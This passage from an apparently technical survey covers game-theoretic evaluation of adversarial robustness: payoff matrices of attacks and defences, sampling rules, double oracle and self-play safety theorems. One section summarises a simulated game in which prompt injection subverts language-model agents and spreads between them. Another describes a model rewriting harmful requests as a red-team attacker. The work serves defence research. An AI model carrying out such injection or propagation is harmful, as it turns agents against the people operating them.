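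Accuracy under these attacks may still overstate how robust the votes are. Every attack in the matrix targets one network or a pair, so no vote of three or more networks was tested against an attack on all its members. Rathbun and colleagues explain that MAGE takes a lot of computation and doesn't work well on more than two networks. When they ran it against three undefended networks at once, a soft vote among the three was still 54.6% accurate. Undefended networks have little robustness, so this number mainly reflects the weakness of the attack.

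Allowing the defender to reject images raised robust accuracy much further, to 82.3% on CIFAR-10 and 57.4% on Tiny ImageNet. The detector rejects an image when labels tie for the most votes, so a group of two rejects whenever its members disagree. A rejection counts as correct on an attacked image and as an error on a clean one. Clean accuracy fell to about 83% on CIFAR-10 and to 63.7% on Tiny ImageNet for the ensemble that reached 57.4% robust accuracy.

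On CIFAR-10, the worst case stayed at 82.3% whether the largest group had two networks or seven, and clean accuracy was always between 82.6% and 83.0%. The attacker's best choice was therefore probably the identity attack from the first section, and the detector was limited by its rejection of ordinary pictures.

That conclusion depends on the attacks being strong enough. In a separate test with undefended networks, a two-network detector on CIFAR-10 kept 60.4% under MAGE but only 10.4% under MAGE-D. On Tiny ImageNet, another detector fell from 85.3% to 0%. An evaluator whose matrix contained only MAGE would have rated both detectors highly.

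### Choosing exits within one network

The strategies in a matrix can be parts of a single network. A multi-exit network has classifiers at several depths, so it can answer easy inputs early and save computing time. In *Rethinking the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Exit Neural Networks in an Attack-Defense Game*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let the defender choose any group of exits and average their outputs. The attacker also chooses a group of exits and computes a perturbation against their average loss. With four exits, each player has 15 possible groups, so the matrix has 225 cells. Five exits give 961 cells, and ten would give more than a million.

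The payoff is robust accuracy. The attack usually works best when it targets exactly the group of exits that the defender uses. Attacking fewer leaves some of the defender's exits untouched, and attacking more spreads the perturbation over exits the defender doesn't use. Most of the matrix's structure comes from this mismatch between the exits attacked and the exits used, as it does in the running example.

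According to their supplement, Xu and colleagues estimated each cell of the matrix from 640 images, after finding that this kept the mean squared error below 0.0001, which corresponds to an error of about one percentage point in a typical cell. They then solved the matrix with linear programming and the software package Nashpy. The 640 images come from the data on which they later score the strategies, so the test isn't strictly on new data, though the overlap is small, at 6.4% of the CIFAR-10 test set. For a four-exit ResNet-18, the preparation took less than two minutes, compared with more than eight hours for a complete evaluation with six attack algorithms.

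The evaluation method AIMER and the defence NEED both use the matrix. AIMER attacks a given network with the best response to how that network chooses its exits. NEED chooses exits at random, using the equilibrium probabilities.

AIMER's best-known result is a robust accuracy "13.52% lower" than earlier evaluations found under AutoAttack. The difference is in percentage points, from 55.9% to 42.4%, for one ResNet-18 that always used its third exit. The earlier evaluation chose the single-exit attack that did the most damage on average over all four exits, which is the wrong criterion for a network that uses only one. Attacking the third exit alone also gives 42.4%, so the lower figure can be found without computing an equilibrium.

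AIMER made less difference when the network varied its exits. For a VGG-16 network that chose between two exits with equal probability, AIMER's result was 2.7 points below the best earlier evaluation. For six networks that stop at the first sufficiently confident exit, the difference was between 0.3 and 1.0 points under AutoAttack, but reached 4.7 points for one of them under PGD with 100 steps. Attacking the wrong exit can therefore cause a large error, but mostly in cases where the right exit is easy to identify by checking which one the network uses.

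The equilibrium itself matters more for NEED. The table gives robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, with the attacker always using AIMER.

| Network and data | Single-exit network | Fixed exit | Exit by confidence | NEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 49.8% | 50.7% | 51.3% | 52.8% |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 43.4% | 42.3% | 42.3% | 45.3% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 43.8% | 49.4% | 49.2% | 50.8% |
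| L2W-DEN, CIFAR-10 | – | 32.8% | 44.1% | 48.0% |
| RANet, CIFAR-10 | – | 38.0% | 44.2% | 45.9% |

NEED beats the best alternative in each row by 1.4 to 3.9 points. It beats the single-exit WideResNet by seven points, but a multi-exit version that always uses the same exit already gains 5.6 of those points.

Part of NEED's advantage may also come from attacks that handle randomness badly. Xu and colleagues combined NEED with four kinds of adversarial training on a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack, NEED gained 3.0 to 5.7 points over a single-exit network. Under a version of PGD that averages its gradients over random draws, two of the four gains shrank to 0.2 points or less, and the other two were 1.2 and 2.8. The supplement suggests that NEED's gains under AutoAttack are large because AutoAttack includes a search that repeatedly queries the classifier, and random exits can make the classifier's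 outputs inconsistent.

An attacker can also average over random draws instead of solving the game, but this takes longer. Against a ResNet-18 that chose its exit by confidence, AIMER left 45.2% accuracy and took 3.9 milliseconds per image. An attack that averaged over 20 draws left 45.1% but took 78 milliseconds. Solving the matrix first therefore mainly saves time when the evaluator has many attacks to run.

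### When one defence is enough

Mixing helps only if no available defence does well against every attack. In the matrix that Sitawarin and colleagues solved in 2023, the defender lacked such a defence, but this was easy to fix. The attacker runs PGD on one of four public models and hopes that the perturbation transfers to the defender's private network. One public model was trained in the ordinary way, two were trained with different kinds of adversarial training, and one was trained on corrupted images. The defender has four networks, each trained on clean images and on the attack from one of the public models.

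This is the game from the first section, with a value of 73.0%. The single network trained on all four attacks has accuracies of 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0% against them, so adding it as a fifth row would raise the value to at least 90.4%. The random draw among specialists does badly because the chosen network often faces an attack it was not trained on.

After this result, Sitawarin and colleagues stopped using the equilibrium to decide how to train. Their final method picks one public model from each kind of training, three or four in total. It usually samples one attack at random in each training step and doesn't require a full payoff matrix. They then tested the trained network with attacks from 24 public models and 11 algorithms and reported the most damaging combination.

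On CIFAR-10, the network kept 88.6% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for the best adversarially trained model with the same architecture. On ImageNet, it kept about 63%, compared with 36.2%. Its clean accuracy stayed within about two points of an undefended network's on both datasets. These tests go well beyond the original matrix, but they exclude an attacker who can compute gradients on the private network.

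Luo, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging*, also found that the optimal strategy was often a single model. They use conformal prediction, in which a classifier returns a set of possible labels instead of one, and a threshold chosen on separate data should ensure that the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time. The payoff is the average number of labels in the set rather than accuracy. The defender minimises this number, because a smaller set is more useful to a doctor, and the attacker maximises it.

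The defences include an ordinary network and networks trained against particular attacks. The attacker can choose among four attacks or leave the images clean, and each defence uses the highest threshold that any of these options requires. Luo and colleagues split their test data, using a quarter to set the thresholds, a quarter to fill the matrix, and half to test the mixture. They solve the game with Nashpy, which checks every possible pair of supports and is practical for so few strategies.

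Their published results for OrganAMNIST, a collection of abdominal CT scans, include the set size for four networks under all five of the attacker's options. We can solve that table by inspection. With the standard scoring method, the network trained against FGSM, a one-step gradient attack, returns at most 1.47 labels on average. It reaches this maximum under PGD, where no other network returns fewer labels. This is a saddle point, so neither player gains by mixing. The tables for the three other scoring methods also have saddle points. The choice of network is less certain than the finding that mixing doesn't help, because a network trained against another attack returns at most 1.51 labels on average and both figures have a reported spread of 0.02.

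A pure equilibrium is unsurprising here, because every attack in the game targets the undefended network rather than a particular defence, so the defender has no reason to switch between defences. In the CIFAR-10 matrix of Rathbun and colleagues, by contrast, every defence has at least one attack designed to break it, and mixing defences raises the defender's guarantee by more than 11 points. Whether the defender benefits from randomising therefore depends partly on how much effort the evaluator put into the attacks.

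The OrganAMNIST results also show a risk of using set size as the payoff. The scoring method VRCP-I gives the smallest sets, with 1.22 labels at its saddle point. But those sets contain the true label only 83.9% of the time, below the 90% target, and the same network reaches only 79.5% on clean images. A defender who minimises set size alone would prefer this method because it leaves out correct labels. The evaluator has to either exclude defences that miss the target before solving the game or add a penalty for missed labels to the payoff.

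## Simulation studies of how to spend a limited measurement budget

The experiments above filled every cell of their matrices, so they can't show how much accuracy would have been lost by measuring fewer payoffs. Simulation studies can measure this loss by hiding the payoffs of a known matrix and using a rule to choose which ones to reveal. The researcher solves the partly revealed matrix for a pair of mixtures, then uses the full matrix to calculate how exploitable they are. Most of the evidence comes from the September 2026 preprint by Lanier and colleagues, whose theorems appear in the section on unmeasured payoffs.

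### Rules for choosing cells

The simplest rule picks cells at random and fills every blank with the same average value.

In *Searching for Approximate Equilibria in Empirical Games*, Jordan, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2008) proposed two rules for choosing what to measure next, based on the payoffs found so far. The first, minimum-regret-first search, looks for a stable pair of pure strategies. Wellman and colleagues explain that it records, for each measured pair, the most either player could gain by a switch whose payoff is already known. This is a lower bound on the pair's regret, since an unmeasured switch might gain more. The search takes the pair with the lowest bound, measures one of its unmeasured switches, and repeats.

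Suppose the search starts in the running example with D1 against A1, where D1 keeps 20%. It next measures D2 against A1, where D2 keeps 80%, so the first pair has a regret of at least 60 points. It then measures D2 against A2, where the attacker gains 40 points by switching from A1. Finally, it measures D1 against A2, where the defender gains 30 points by switching from D2. The search has now measured all four cells, and the best pair still has a regret of 30 points because this game has no pure equilibrium. The evaluator has to solve the measured matrix separately to find the equilibrium mixtures.

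The second rule, information-gain search, is meant for noisy payoffs. It estimates how likely each pair is to have the lowest regret, then takes the measurement expected to give the most information about which pair does.

Progressive sampling samples all remaining cells in rounds and drops those that can't affect the answer. *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2022) adds versions with stronger guarantees, including PS-REG-M, which covers approximate mixed equilibria. Backward profile search, described in *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023), suits a pool of strategies that grows over time. It starts with the newest strategies, which are the most likely to appear in an equilibrium, and works back through the older ones.

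### Regret-weighted sampling

Lanier and colleagues' own method predicts the blanks and uses the predictions to decide what to measure:

1. Describe each strategy by a fingerprint of its behaviour or, failing that, by an identity tag.
2. Train three small neural networks to predict payoffs, each on a different random resample of the measured cells. Their average is the prediction for a blank cell, and their disagreement σᵢⱼ is its uncertainty. With fewer than eight measured cells, use a simple model of row and column effects instead.
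3. Create 32 random versions of the game. Each keeps 80% of the strategies on each side and fills the blanks with random draws around the predictions. Solve them all.
4. Average the defender's 32 mixtures, and the attacker's. Blend each average with the uniform distribution, which gets a weight of 25%, to obtain p̃ and q̃.
5. Score each blank cell by p̃ᵢq̃ⱼσᵢⱼ. Measure the cell with the highest score with probability 85%, and a random cell otherwise.
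6. Retrain the networks after each third of the budget. When the budget runs out, fill the remaining blanks with predictions and solve the matrix.

Step 4 averages the mixtures before multiplying them, which matters when the versions disagree. Suppose half of the versions play D1 against A1 and the other half play D2 against A2. Averaging the products would give weight only to those two cells. Multiplying the averages also gives weight to D1 against A2 and D2 against A1, which the evaluator needs to decide between the two solutions. The blending protects against all 32 versions being wrong in the same way, because with 21 strategies per side, a strategy that no version uses still gets a weight of 1.2%.

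### Results on two synthetic games

Lanier and colleagues tested the rules on two 21 × 21 general-sum games. In the latent-quality game, each strategy has a hidden number, and the payoffs are calculated by multiplying the two players' numbers and adding a small bonus. Each player mixes only two strategies at equilibrium. The other game is Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides five soldiers among three battlefields. This gives each player 21 strategies, 12 of which are used at equilibrium.

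Each run starts with three strategies per side. Over twelve rounds, both players add best replies to the current mixtures until each has 14 strategies. In every round, the evaluator may take readings for 5% of the cells in the current pool. A reading averages four simulator runs, whose noise has a standard deviation of a tenth of the payoff range. The table gives the average final exploitability over 16 random seeds, on a scale where 0.01 would correspond to one percentage point of robust accuracy.

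| Method | Latent quality | Colonel Blotto | Simulator runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-weighted sampling | 0.024 | 0.082 | 256 |
| Random cells, predicted blanks | 0.058 | 0.162 | 256 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 0.091 | 0.222 | 256 |
| Information-gain search | 0.113 | 0.276 | 256 |
| Random cells, constant in blanks | 0.113 | 0.293 | 256 |
| Progressive sampling | 0.223 | 0.627 | 256 |
| Every cell measured | 0.036 | 0.045 | 784 |

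Regret-weighted sampling did better than minimum-regret-first search in both games, and the differences are statistically significant. Compared with measuring every cell, it did better on the latent-quality game, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.057), and significantly worse on Blotto (p = 0.004).

The budget of 5% per round allows 64 readings over twelve rounds, which could cover about a third of the 196 cells in the final pool. The experiment therefore doesn't show that measuring 5% of a finished matrix is enough.

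On both games, prediction accounts for 62% of the total gain over random sampling, and the choice of cells accounts for the other 38%. On the latent-quality game, filling unmeasured cells with predictions instead of a constant reduced exploitability from 0.113 to 0.058, and choosing cells by score reduced it further to 0.024. Random selection with predictions also had lower average exploitability than minimum-regret-first search, so much of the combined method's lead over that search probably comes from the predictions rather than from better choices of what to measure.

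The latent-quality game is unusually easy to predict because its payoff matrices have rank one by construction, and the simple model of step 2 has the same form. This also explains how a partial evaluation could match a complete one, since a prediction pools information from many noisy cells and can therefore be more accurate than a direct reading. When Lanier and colleagues fitted a rank-one matrix to a complete set of noisy readings, exploitability fell by half. Predictions could not replace measurements in Blotto, which has no such simple structure.

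The fingerprints also help, but only if they carry information about payoffs. In a smaller test with five seeds, replacing them with random numbers raised the method's exploitability on the latent-quality game from 0.045 to 0.060. Minimum-regret-first search, which uses no fingerprints, scored 0.053. The gap between minimum-regret-first search and regret-weighted sampling was much smaller in this test than in the main one, which suggests that it varies a lot between sets of seeds.

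Lanier and colleagues also compared scoring rules while holding the predictions fixed. Scoring cells by uncertainty alone gave 0.040 on the latent-quality game and 0.116 on Blotto. Sokota and colleagues' 2019 rule, which samples near candidate equilibria, gave 0.032 and 0.120. The chosen rule beat Sokota's rule significantly only on Blotto. An earlier version of the chosen rule, which averaged the products and had no blending, gave 0.048 and 0.096. Because the chosen rule is the best of seven on the same games and seeds, its lead over the runners-up may shrink on new games.

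### Why progressive sampling came last

Progressive sampling performed badly because it could not start. Its published schedule begins with 294 samples per cell, but the last round of the experiment allows only ten readings in total. It therefore collected no data and returned a solution based on its starting information.

Lanier and colleagues ran a separate test of PS-REG-M with larger budgets on fixed 21 × 21 matrices, using four seeds and an earlier version of their own rule. PS-REG-M pruned nothing until the budget reached 100 times the size of the matrix. It then pruned 0.5% of the payoffs on the latent-quality game and 6.1% on Blotto. Its exploitability was 0.003 and 0.017 respectively, statistically indistinguishable from that of regret-weighted sampling.

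Part of the difference below that budget comes from how the methods treat cells they can't certify. On Blotto, a version that samples every cell equally had an exploitability of 0.440 after 100 readings per cell. In another of the preprint's tests, solving a matrix with one reading per cell gave 0.043. The sampling methods were probably discarding useful measurements that were not yet precise enough for a formal guarantee. An evaluator who doesn't need the guarantee should solve the matrix of measured averages.

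### How tight the bounds were

Because Lanier and colleagues had the true matrix, they could also compare their error bounds with actual exploitability. They ran 240 tests on fixed matrices, covering three games, five budgets from 5% to 70% of the cells, and 16 seeds. The third game was the latent-quality game with uninformative fingerprints.

The signed bound, which counts only harmful errors and weights them by the opponent's mixture, averaged a quarter of the standard 2τ bound. In the median run it was 2.3 times the exploitability, compared with 11.4 times for the standard bound. It held in every run when the solver's own error was included, but failed in three Blotto runs otherwise. An evaluator can't compute either bound in practice, because both require the true payoffs.

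The certificate that uses only measured cells was much looser. In 48 runs that covered the rows and columns of the estimated supports, it averaged about 0.94 on the two latent-quality games and 0.52 on Blotto, while average exploitability was between 0.017 and 0.062. Most of the remaining slack came from having only four simulator runs per cell. On the latent-quality games, where 80 cells are enough, certifying an exploitability of 0.25 would take 16 runs per cell, or 1,280 runs in total. Certifying 0.05 would take 32,640 runs, about 18 times as many as measuring the whole matrix at four runs per cell.

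The bootstrap gives a less cautious estimate by recomputing the regret of the proposed mixtures on many resampled matrices. In Wellman and colleagues' example, a two-by-two auction game with 20 samples per cell, the theoretical bound allowed each payoff to be off by 5.63, while 95% of the bootstrapped regrets were below about 0.72 and the true regret was 0.01. But the bootstrap has no finite-sample guarantee, and it accounts only for noise in measured cells, not errors in predicted ones.

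### Simulated networks and prompt injection

Lanier and colleagues also tested the rules on games set in simulated computer networks. One of them, the Agentic Network Security Game, models a network of language-model agents that pass work to one another. The attacker uses prompt injection, planting instructions in content that an agent reads so that it pursues the attacker's goal alongside its normal task. A subverted agent can pass the instructions on to others. The defender can audit an agent, give it a new prompt, reset it or cut its connections, but audits are noisy. The attacker can't see resets and has to probe agents to learn which ones it still controls.

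The test matrix had only seven strategies per side. Every method started with a measured 6 × 6 block, which left 13 of the 49 cells to choose from. Regret-weighted sampling reached the lowest exploitability after measuring one of them. Random selection with the same predictions needed four. Minimum-regret-first search and random sampling with a constant needed most of the 13.

This is good evidence that the scoring rule can find the cell that matters, but weak evidence about language models. The game reduces each agent to a benign or malicious mode and the age of its context, and Lanier and colleagues don't name any language model that they ran. The neural networks, given only identity tags, also predicted the 13 blanks worse than a constant prediction would have, so Lanier and colleagues used the simple row-and-column model throughout.

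The scoring rule helped less in two other simulators. In CyGym, an ordinary network-security game with 11 cells to measure, choosing cells at random and predicting the rest worked almost as well as choosing them by score. In Cyberwheel, the noise was larger than the differences between payoffs, and all the methods that measured cells performed about the same.

### Adaptive sampling for α-Rank

The best measurements to take depend on what the evaluator wants to compute. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, by Rowland and colleagues, studies adaptive sampling for α-Rank, which ranks strategies using a process modelled on evolution rather than an equilibrium.

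Applied to an attack-defence matrix, α-Rank treats each pair of a defence and an attack as a state. At each step, the process proposes that one player switch to another strategy. If the switch would raise that player's payoff by Δ, the process moves to the new pair with probability

η (1 − exp(−αΔ)) / (1 − exp(−αmΔ)),

where η is 1 divided by the number of possible switches, m is the size of an imagined population (not the number of defences), and α controls how strongly the process favours better strategies. A pair's score is the share of time the process spends there in the long run. As α grows, the process accepts almost every improving switch and almost no harmful one.

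In the running example, the improving switches form a cycle through all four cells, so α-Rank gives each cell 25%, and D1 ties with D2 and A1 with A2. If both players use these shares as mixtures, each tosses a fair coin, as in the first section, and the exploitability is 7.5 points. With very large α, the scores also don't depend on the size of the payoff differences. If D1 kept only 41% against A2 instead of 70%, the game's value would fall from 53.3% to 40.7% and the defender's optimal probability for D1 would rise from 44% to 66%, but α-Rank would give the same four scores.

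Sampling is simpler when α is large, because the evaluator only has to determine which of two cells in the same row or column has the higher payoff. Rowland and colleagues sample both cells until their confidence intervals no longer overlap. They tested this method on random games, a table of results between ten simulated soccer teams, and a three-player poker game, drawing noisy outcomes from the known payoffs.

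The soccer table requires 900 such comparisons, and the strict versions of the method used the entire budget of 100,000 matches. Requiring greater confidence could even make the result worse. Versions that finished one comparison before starting the next used most of the budget on a few difficult pairs and left many others unresolved. Allowing a small overlap between intervals, combined with using intervals designed for win-or-lose outcomes, cut the number of samples on the random games by about a factor of ten. Allowing overlap gives up the guarantee, but the error rate stayed fairly low.

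A 21 × 21 attack-defence matrix would need 8,820 comparisons. Near-copies of an attack would make many of these comparisons require a very large number of measurements, and the method never finishes if two payoffs are exactly equal. An evaluator who wants the equilibrium value can leave such ties unresolved, because either copy will do.

Rowland and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of low-rank completion on the soccer table. They hid some of the cells and filled them in by assuming that the win probabilities, the odds, or the log-odds had low rank. Assuming low-rank log-odds generally gave the ranking closest to the true one. They suggest completion when the measurement budget is too small to play every pair even once, and adaptive sampling otherwise.

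### Classifiers and language-model defences

Neither Lanier and colleagues nor Rowland and colleagues tested their rules on a matrix measured from actual classifiers or language-model defences. Such matrices differ from the simulated ones in structure, noise and the resources needed to measure them.

The structure of the matrix probably matters most. In the CIFAR-10 matrix of Rathbun and colleagues, the equilibrium uses five of the seven defences. If the attacker also mixes five of the 49 attacks, as is usual when the equilibrium is unique, the evaluator must measure 255 of the 343 cells (74%) to rule out errors from predicting the unmeasured ones. That share is much closer to the 82% for Blotto than to the 18% for the latent-quality game. Attacks made for particular defences also cause errors in the simple prediction model, as in the earlier game with ten matched attacks.

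An evaluator who compares a fixed list of attacks and defences also has no earlier rounds to learn from. Lanier and colleagues acknowledge that minimum-regret-first search works better when the pool is fixed and the budget is small. Their method seems better suited to a laboratory that keeps adding attacks and defences to the same matrix over months.

In the simulations, measuring any cell uses the same amount of the measurement budget. When all defences can share an attack's perturbations, or a fixed list of malicious prompts, measuring whole columns makes more sense than measuring single cells. The simulations are a better guide when the attack has to search for a new perturbation or prompt against each defence.

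Measuring cells one at a time may also waste parallel hardware, but measuring them in batches gave higher exploitability on Blotto. With a budget of 20% of the matrix, exploitability was 0.073 when the method recomputed its scores after every cell and 0.163 when it measured up to 64 cells at once, although this test used only four seeds.

Each measurement in the synthetic games has a standard error of 0.05, the same as testing a classifier with 50% accuracy on about 100 images. Many evaluations use 1,000 or more images, so predictions would have less noise to average out and would be less likely to match full measurement. For language-model defences, if another model judges whether each attack succeeded, repeating the test doesn't remove that judge's systematic mistakes.

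A direct test on classifiers would take little work, because Rathbun and colleagues published every cell of their matrix. A researcher could hide the 343 cells, use each rule to choose some to reveal, and compare the guarantee of the resulting defence mixture with the full matrix's value of 57.2%.

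## Tests with attacks that were not in the matrix

Even a complete and exact matrix covers only the attacks in its columns. For example, the 57.2% value of the CIFAR-10 matrix holds against the 49 attacks that Rathbun and colleagues ran and against mixtures of them, but it may not hold against a new attack.

Adding an attack to a matrix can't raise its value, and adding a defence can't lower it. Let g(p), the guarantee of a defence mixture p, be its lowest accuracy against the attacks in the matrix. The value v(M) is the highest g(p) over all mixtures. If p has accuracy a(p) against a new attack, its guarantee becomes the smaller of g(p) and a(p). No mixture's guarantee rises, so the value can't rise. If a defence is added instead, the defender can give it probability zero and keep the old guarantee, so the value can't fall. A new attack lowers the value only if every optimal mixture has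 accuracy below v(M) against it.

For a defender who has already settled on a pool of defences, the only omissions from the matrix that matter are attacks. Leaving them out can make the solved matrix overstate what the pool guarantees but, sampling error aside, never understate it.

Suppose the matrix in the running example omits an attack A4 that leaves D1 at 45% and D2 at 35%. Against A4, the old mixture, which plays D1 with probability 4/9, keeps only (4/9) × 45% + (5/9) × 35% = 39.4%, not 53.3%. Solving the matrix again with A4 included raises the probability of D1 to 9/14 and gives a value of 41.4%. The attacker now plays A4 with probability 6/7 and A1 with probability 1/7, and no longer uses A2. The original guarantee was therefore 13.9 points too high, and knowing about A4 in advance would have recovered only two of those points. As with the six extra attacks on Tiny ImageNet, only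 a new defence could recover most of the loss.

### Attacks computed against a whole set of classifiers

An attack designed against the mixture itself is the obvious candidate for a column missing from the matrix. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, treat each image as a separate game. The defender chooses among n classifiers and the attacker may add any noise vector within an l2 limit, so this matrix has infinitely many columns.

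Their method runs multiplicative weights, the solver from the section on fast solvers, on the classifiers alone, without writing out the matrix. In each round, a best-response oracle (a routine that returns the best pure strategy against a given mixture) finds the noise vector that maximizes the total weight of the classifiers it fools. Those classifiers then lose weight, so the choice of the next vector depends more on the others. After on the order of ln n / δ² rounds, an attacker who picks one of these vectors at random is within δ of the optimum.

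The guarantee depends on the oracle being exact. With k classes, n classifiers divide the input space into at most kⁿ regions, and each classifier gives the same label throughout a region. If the classifiers are linear, every region is convex, so the oracle can find the nearest point in each one. Five classifiers with three classes make at most 243 regions, which is few enough to search, but five ImageNet networks with 1,000 classes make up to 10¹⁵, and those regions are not convex. Perdomo and Singer prove that the search is NP-hard in general, even for two-class linear classifiers, when the number of classifiers can grow with the input dimension. For neural networks, they use projected gradient descent on a weighted sum of losses, each of which drops to zero once its classifier is fooled.

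They tested the method on five linear classifiers for the digits 0 to 2, each of which saw a random quarter of the pixels, and on five undefended ImageNet networks. The table gives the accuracy of whichever classifier does best on each image, averaged over 100 images. No mixture of the five classifiers can be more accurate than this against the same attack.

| Attack | Linear classifiers | ImageNet networks |
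|---|---|---|
| Best attack on one classifier | 100% | 99% |
| Attack on the averaged ensemble | 55% | 55% |
| One best response to the uniform mixture | 30% | 36% |
| Multiplicative weights, approximate oracle | 52% | 24.2% |
| Multiplicative weights, exact oracle | 16.8% | – |

An ordinary attack matrix would have shown almost none of this weakness. The best attack on a single linear classifier left the five classifiers with an average accuracy of 80%, as it would if it fooled only its target. A matrix with one such attack per classifier would therefore have a value of roughly 80%, but the attacker can hold every mixture of the classifiers to 16.8% accuracy.

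The linear test also shows how much an imperfect search weakens the attack. The same method left the defender with 52% using the approximate oracle, compared with 16.8% using the exact one. For two-class linear classifiers, gradient search provably works if a single perturbation can fool all of them, but Perdomo and Singer deliberately set the noise limit too low to guarantee that such a perturbation exists. Nobody can run the exact oracle on ImageNet, so 24.2% is only an upper limit on what the defender keeps at equilibrium.

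### Randomised ensembles under a better attack

Pinot and colleagues, whose theorem on mixtures appears in the section on proofs, also trained a two-network mixture for CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy under a version of PGD adapted to mixtures was about 15% higher than that of a single adversarially trained network. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) shows that the gain came from a weakness in the test.

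Adapted PGD follows the gradient of the expected loss, which is the standard advice for attacking random defences. Suppose an image sits at the origin of a plane, the limit is an l2 distance of 1, and a fair coin decides between two linear classifiers. The first fails beyond a distance of 0.9 to the right and the second beyond 0.9 upwards. A step of length 1 in either direction fools one classifier and halves the accuracy. But the gradient of the average loss points along the diagonal, and a step of length 1 that way goes only 0.71 to the right and 0.71 up, which fools neither classifier. The evaluator therefore records an accuracy of 100%, although the best attack would reduce it to 50%. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for linear classifiers, each step of adapted PGD attacks an averaged classifier that need not belong to the ensemble.

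Their replacement, ARC, goes through the members one at a time and keeps a change to the perturbation only if the mixture's expected accuracy doesn't rise. For linear classifiers, it provably finds a damaging perturbation whenever one exists and all members classify the clean image correctly. In tests on mixtures with five network architectures, ARC always reduced the mixture's robust accuracy below that of the single adversarially trained network the mixture had seemed to beat.

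*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, their follow-up, gives a check that needs no new attack. Let the defender draw the first of two classifiers with probability α. If the attacker may choose any perturbation for each image, there are five cases:

- Nothing fools either classifier, and the image adds no risk.
- Only the first can be fooled, which adds α.
- Only the second can be fooled, which adds 1 − α.
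- One perturbation fools both, which adds 1.
- Each can be fooled, but never by the same perturbation, which adds the larger of α and 1 − α.

The total risk is linear in α on each side of 1/2, so its minimum is at 0, 1/2 or 1. By the matching-penny condition from the section on proofs, an even split beats the better classifier exactly when the share of images in the last case exceeds the difference between the two classifiers' risks. For example, if the classifiers have robust accuracies of 50% and 45% and the last case covers 20% of the images, the even split has a robust accuracy of 57.5%. If the last case covers only 3%, the defender should use the first classifier alone. The 4/9 in the running example is consistent with this result because the attacker there must choose one attack for all images.

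Pinot and colleagues' mixture fails this check. They reported 0.9 and 0.1 as the best probabilities, but these can't be the only optimum, and their second network had no robustness of its own. The robust accuracy of a mixture with such a network can't exceed 50% or the first network's own robust accuracy, whichever is higher. The follow-up's training method, BARRE, has a more modest benefit than the original claim. It produces mixtures that are about as robust as adversarially trained networks or averaged ensembles and take a fraction of the computation.

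Language-model defences have a similar problem. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues for the point that models trained to deflect known attacks remain vulnerable to attackers who change their strategy.

### Letting the matrix grow

If the danger is a missing best response, the evaluator can search for one and add it. Double oracle, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, does this for both players:

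1. Solve the restricted game, which is the matrix over the attacks and defences collected so far, for mixtures p and q.
2. Search all permitted attacks for the one that lowers the accuracy of p the most, and call that accuracy ℓ.
3. Search all permitted defences for the one that keeps the most accuracy against q, and call that accuracy u.
4. Stop if u − ℓ is at most a chosen ε. Otherwise add both strategies to the matrix, measure the new cells and repeat.

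Because the searches cover every permitted strategy, u − ℓ is the duality gap of p and q in the full game, whose value lies between ℓ and u. The gap is zero in the restricted game, so a positive gap means that at least one search has found a strategy outside it. If both players have finitely many strategies, this can happen only finitely many times, so the procedure must end even with ε = 0.

Here is the procedure on the running example with A4 included, starting from D1 and A1.

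| Round | Restricted game | Its value | ℓ | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D1 against A1 | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | D1 and D2 against A1 | 80% | 35% | 80% |
| 3 | D1 and D2 against A1 and A4 | 41.4% | 41.4% | 41.4% |

The restricted game's value rises from 20% to 80% and then falls to 41.4%, because each new defence can raise it and each new attack can lower it. Until the procedure stops, only ℓ and u give reliable information about the full game. A2 never enters the matrix because it is never the best reply.

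Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Wellman and colleagues credit to a 2017 paper by Lanctot and colleagues, use the same loop in games too large for an exact search. Each round goes as follows:

1. Estimate the payoffs between the current policies by simulation.
2. Compute a mixture for each player, usually an equilibrium, though other rules such as equal probabilities are possible.
3. Train a new policy for each player by reinforcement learning against the opponent's mixture.
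4. Add the new policies, unless neither gains more than a small amount over the current mixtures, in which case stop.

This stopping rule looks the same as the one for double oracle but guarantees much less. Let ℓ′ be the accuracy of p under the attack that training actually finds. A stronger attack may exist, so ℓ′ is only an upper limit on ℓ, but the guarantee needs a lower limit. If the search were proven to always come within γ of the best attack, ℓ′ − γ would be a valid lower limit, and stopping would certify a gap of ε + γ. An exact oracle for linear classifiers makes γ zero, but for a neural network γ is unknown. In the running example, a search that can't find A4 returns A1 or A2, finds no improvement on 53.3% and stops, although the defender's true accuracy is 39.4%. In Perdomo and Singer's linear test, the gradient search erred by 35 points.

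A poor search for defences does less harm than a poor search for attacks. It makes u too low and may miss a better defence, but it doesn't change what the mixture p guarantees. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore spend more of it on the attack search. A proof that no perturbation within the limit succeeds would provide the missing lower bound without any search. Randomised smoothing can give such a proof under an l2 limit.

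### Two safety theorems for self-play

Some developers train an attacking and a defending language model directly against each other, without building a matrix. Each model learns from the opponent's current version rather than from a mixture of all earlier ones. Their stated goal is an equilibrium of the full game, which two recent papers prove would be safe.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, present Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both roles. As attacker it rewrites a harmful or harmless request, as defender it answers the result, and a separate judge model scores the exchange. In their theorem, an unsafe answer has a payoff of −1, a safe answer has a payoff between 0 and 1, and a plain refusal has a payoff of 0. The theorem states that at an equilibrium of this zero-sum game the defender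 answers every prompt safely. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender answers some prompt unsafely.
2. An attacker who always sends that prompt holds the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium payoff is −1.
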